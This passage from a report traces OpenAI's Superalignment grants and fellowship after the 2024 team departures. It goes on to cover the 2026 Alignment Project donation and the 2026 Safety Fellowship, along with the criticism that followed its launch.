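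Altman and Brockman's post also suggested a change in research priorities. Kahn took it to mean more testing of models under development and less work on theoretical ways to make much more powerful future models safe. Fast Grants had been set up mainly for research on those future models.

### The departures and the grant timetable

The table lists the departures alongside the timetable OpenAI gave applicants. The dates after April 2024 are based on an assumed fellowship start in mid-April.

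| Date | Grants | Team and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Applications close | |
| 17 March 2024 | OpenAI's answers due | |
| April 2024 | First payments due by mid-month | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner and Izmailov |
| Early May 2024 | | Chris Clark leaves |
| 14 May 2024 | | Sutskever and Leike announce their departures |
| 17 May 2024 | | News of the dissolution |
| Mid-July 2024 | First quarterly update due | |
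| Mid-April 2025 | Fellowship year ends | |

At least six of the 18 people whom OpenAI credited on the grants announcement had left the company by mid-May 2024: Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Clark, Sutskever and Leike. Some of the other 12 may have left by the end of the year.

Clark's departure got less attention than Leike's or Sutskever's, but it may have mattered more to grantees. Fast Company Middle East reported that he had been OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives. That job could well have included administering grants. Together, Clark and Aschenbrenner may have known more than anyone else at OpenAI about how the programme was supposed to run.

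### Whether OpenAI paid the awards

If OpenAI kept to its timetable, it paid the first grantees about a month before it dissolved the team. The dissolution probably put fellows at less risk than people with longer grants, some of whom may have needed a yearly review by OpenAI before each payment. OpenAI had not mentioned instalments for the fellowship, though it had not promised to pay the stipend all at once either.

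The best evidence that the programme outlasted the team is a $200,000 ordinary grant to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. The university announced the grant on 18 September 2024, four months after the dissolution, in *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). In 2025, UVA Engineering still had a page describing Meng's project as "supported by a Superalignment Fast Grant".

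The university did not say when the money arrived. In September, five months after OpenAI had aimed to make its first payments, the university wrote that Meng would "soon undertake" the project. OpenAI may have paid late, or Meng may have waited for the new academic year.

Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, a problem close to weak-to-strong generalization. Meng also planned to study how training should change as human knowledge changes, and to compare human-made training data with AI-made data. OpenAI was therefore still funding work on one of the Superalignment team's main problems after the team was dissolved.

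The grant was the same size as Ashwinee Panda's. The university also gave the familiar figures 50 and 2,700, but as counts of proposals rather than applicants, so the number of people who applied may have been different.

The evidence about the fellowship itself comes from the two papers that credit it. Lang's paper appeared in the month of the dissolution, so it offers little evidence of what happened afterwards. Lee's acknowledgement, from November 2025, is more useful, but Lee could have been thanking OpenAI for money paid before the team closed. OpenAI probably paid both of them, but neither paper gives dates or amounts.

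### Support for fellows, and the missing second round

It is harder to tell whether fellows got the other support OpenAI had offered. There seems to be no public account of the Slack group, the office hours, or anyone at OpenAI reading the quarterly updates. All four updates for a fellowship that began in mid-April would have been due after the dissolution.

The support could have continued, because most of the team's remaining members still worked at OpenAI at first, but fewer and fewer people were available to help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that, by his estimate, only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety were left. A fellow who wanted to talk to an OpenAI alignment researcher that autumn probably had far fewer to choose from than OpenAI had expected when it designed the programme.

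OpenAI does not appear to have announced a second round of Fast Grants or renewed any of the fellowships. It had hoped to continue the fellowship "if this goes well", but it does not seem to have published an assessment or a reason for stopping. The dissolution is the obvious explanation, since the people who had planned the programme were leaving and the company was focusing more on the models it was then building. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it might have ended the programme for other reasons, such as disappointing results.

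### Money for the Alignment Project

OpenAI returned to funding outside alignment research on a similar scale in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. If Eric Schmidt paid half of the $10 million for Fast Grants, as seems plausible, OpenAI gave more of its own money to the Alignment Project than to Fast Grants.

OpenAI did not choose the recipients. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the existing selection process and would only allow the fund to support more of the projects it had already vetted. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final proposals, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Schmidt Sciences had backed the fund from the start, so OpenAI and Schmidt's philanthropy were again paying for alignment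 research together, but with UK AISI in charge.

The research was also broader than the Superalignment team's agenda. OpenAI argued that AI companies should do the work that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers were often just as well placed to explore new concepts and theories. Such work would be especially valuable if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems.

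One funded project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, applies the economics of rules and incentives to AI. Part of it looks at what becomes possible when people can design an AI system to forget things. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make it easier to predict which solution a training method will reach. This is close to the problem of implicit bias that Zhiyuan Li was already working on when he received a Fast Grant.

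Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI did not mention any awards reserved for graduate students, so the donation did not clearly replace the fellowship.

### The 2026 Safety Fellowship

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which it described as a pilot (OpenAI, 2026). It did not present the fellowship as a continuation of the 2023 programme. The table compares the two.

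| | Superalignment Fellowship, 2023 | Safety Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Graduate students, with or without alignment experience | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners from many fields |
| Length | One year | Nearly five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Pay | $75,000 stipend | Monthly stipend, amount not announced |
| Compute | Part of a further $75,000 for compute and research | Compute support and credits for using OpenAI's models, amounts not announced |
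| Mentoring | Slack group and planned office hours | OpenAI mentors and a group of other fellows |
| Place | Not specified | Shared workspace in Berkeley, California, or remote |
| Research areas | Weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and others | Safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of AI agents, severe misuse and others |
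| Required output | Quarterly updates and published results | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

The new fellowship offers much closer supervision but lasts less than half as long. Graduate students could presumably apply, since OpenAI said it cared more about research ability than credentials, but it no longer reserved places for them. A five-month placement may also be harder to fit around a PhD than funding a student could use at their own university.

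The research areas shifted toward the problems of current AI products. In 2023 OpenAI had concentrated on superhuman AI, but it now asked for work relevant to "existing and future systems". The new priority areas do not include weak-to-strong generalization or interpretability, although the list is not exhaustive. The closest link to the old agenda is oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human involvement.

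According to some accounts, the new fellowship pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 of computing a month. OpenAI gave neither figure in its announcement and referred applicants to the application form for details. Both figures are the same as those Anthropic advertises for its own fellowship, so OpenAI may have matched its rival's terms, or people may have confused the two programmes.

If the figures are right, a fellow would receive about $80,000 in pay and $71,000 in computing over the whole placement. The total would be almost the same as the 2023 award, but over less than half the time.

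Anthropic also says more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar figure for the Superalignment Fellowship. Anthropic's list of possible mentors includes Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's alignment research, so a student who wants to work with him would now have to apply there.

### Criticism at the launch

OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in tax filings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction and similar disasters, an OpenAI representative replied,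 "That's not, like, a thing."

Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. OpenAI could have chosen when to post the announcement, but it is unlikely to have put together a fellowship with dates, a workspace and an application process in a few hours.

The more serious criticism was that OpenAI was funding safety research outside the company without rebuilding its own safety teams. The Next Web listed two more teams that OpenAI had closed since Superalignment: AGI Readiness in October 2024, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, the month of the Alignment Project donation. Fellows would not have access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they could not do all the work of an in-house team. Campus Technology added in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* that OpenAI had not explained how it would use fellows' findings in product decisions.

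OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web published its article. Two months earlier, it had described outside research as a complement to its own and said it invested heavily in alignment. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, and OpenAI has continued to publish on alignment, including an October 2026 post on how it detects misalignment in its most advanced models. But the fellowship only pays people outside the company, so it does not address the criticism about in-house teams.

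OpenAI reorganised its safety work again before the fellowship began. In July 2026, two weeks before the deadline for telling applicants whether they had a place, its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The new fellows may depend less on OpenAI's staff than their predecessors did, because they can work alongside other fellows at Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that provides the workspace and answers applicants' questions.

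The first fellows were due to start on 14 September 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced who they are or how many it chose. On 10 November, none of the nine most recent items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page was about them, but those items went back only to 7 October, so OpenAI could have named the fellows earlier or elsewhere.
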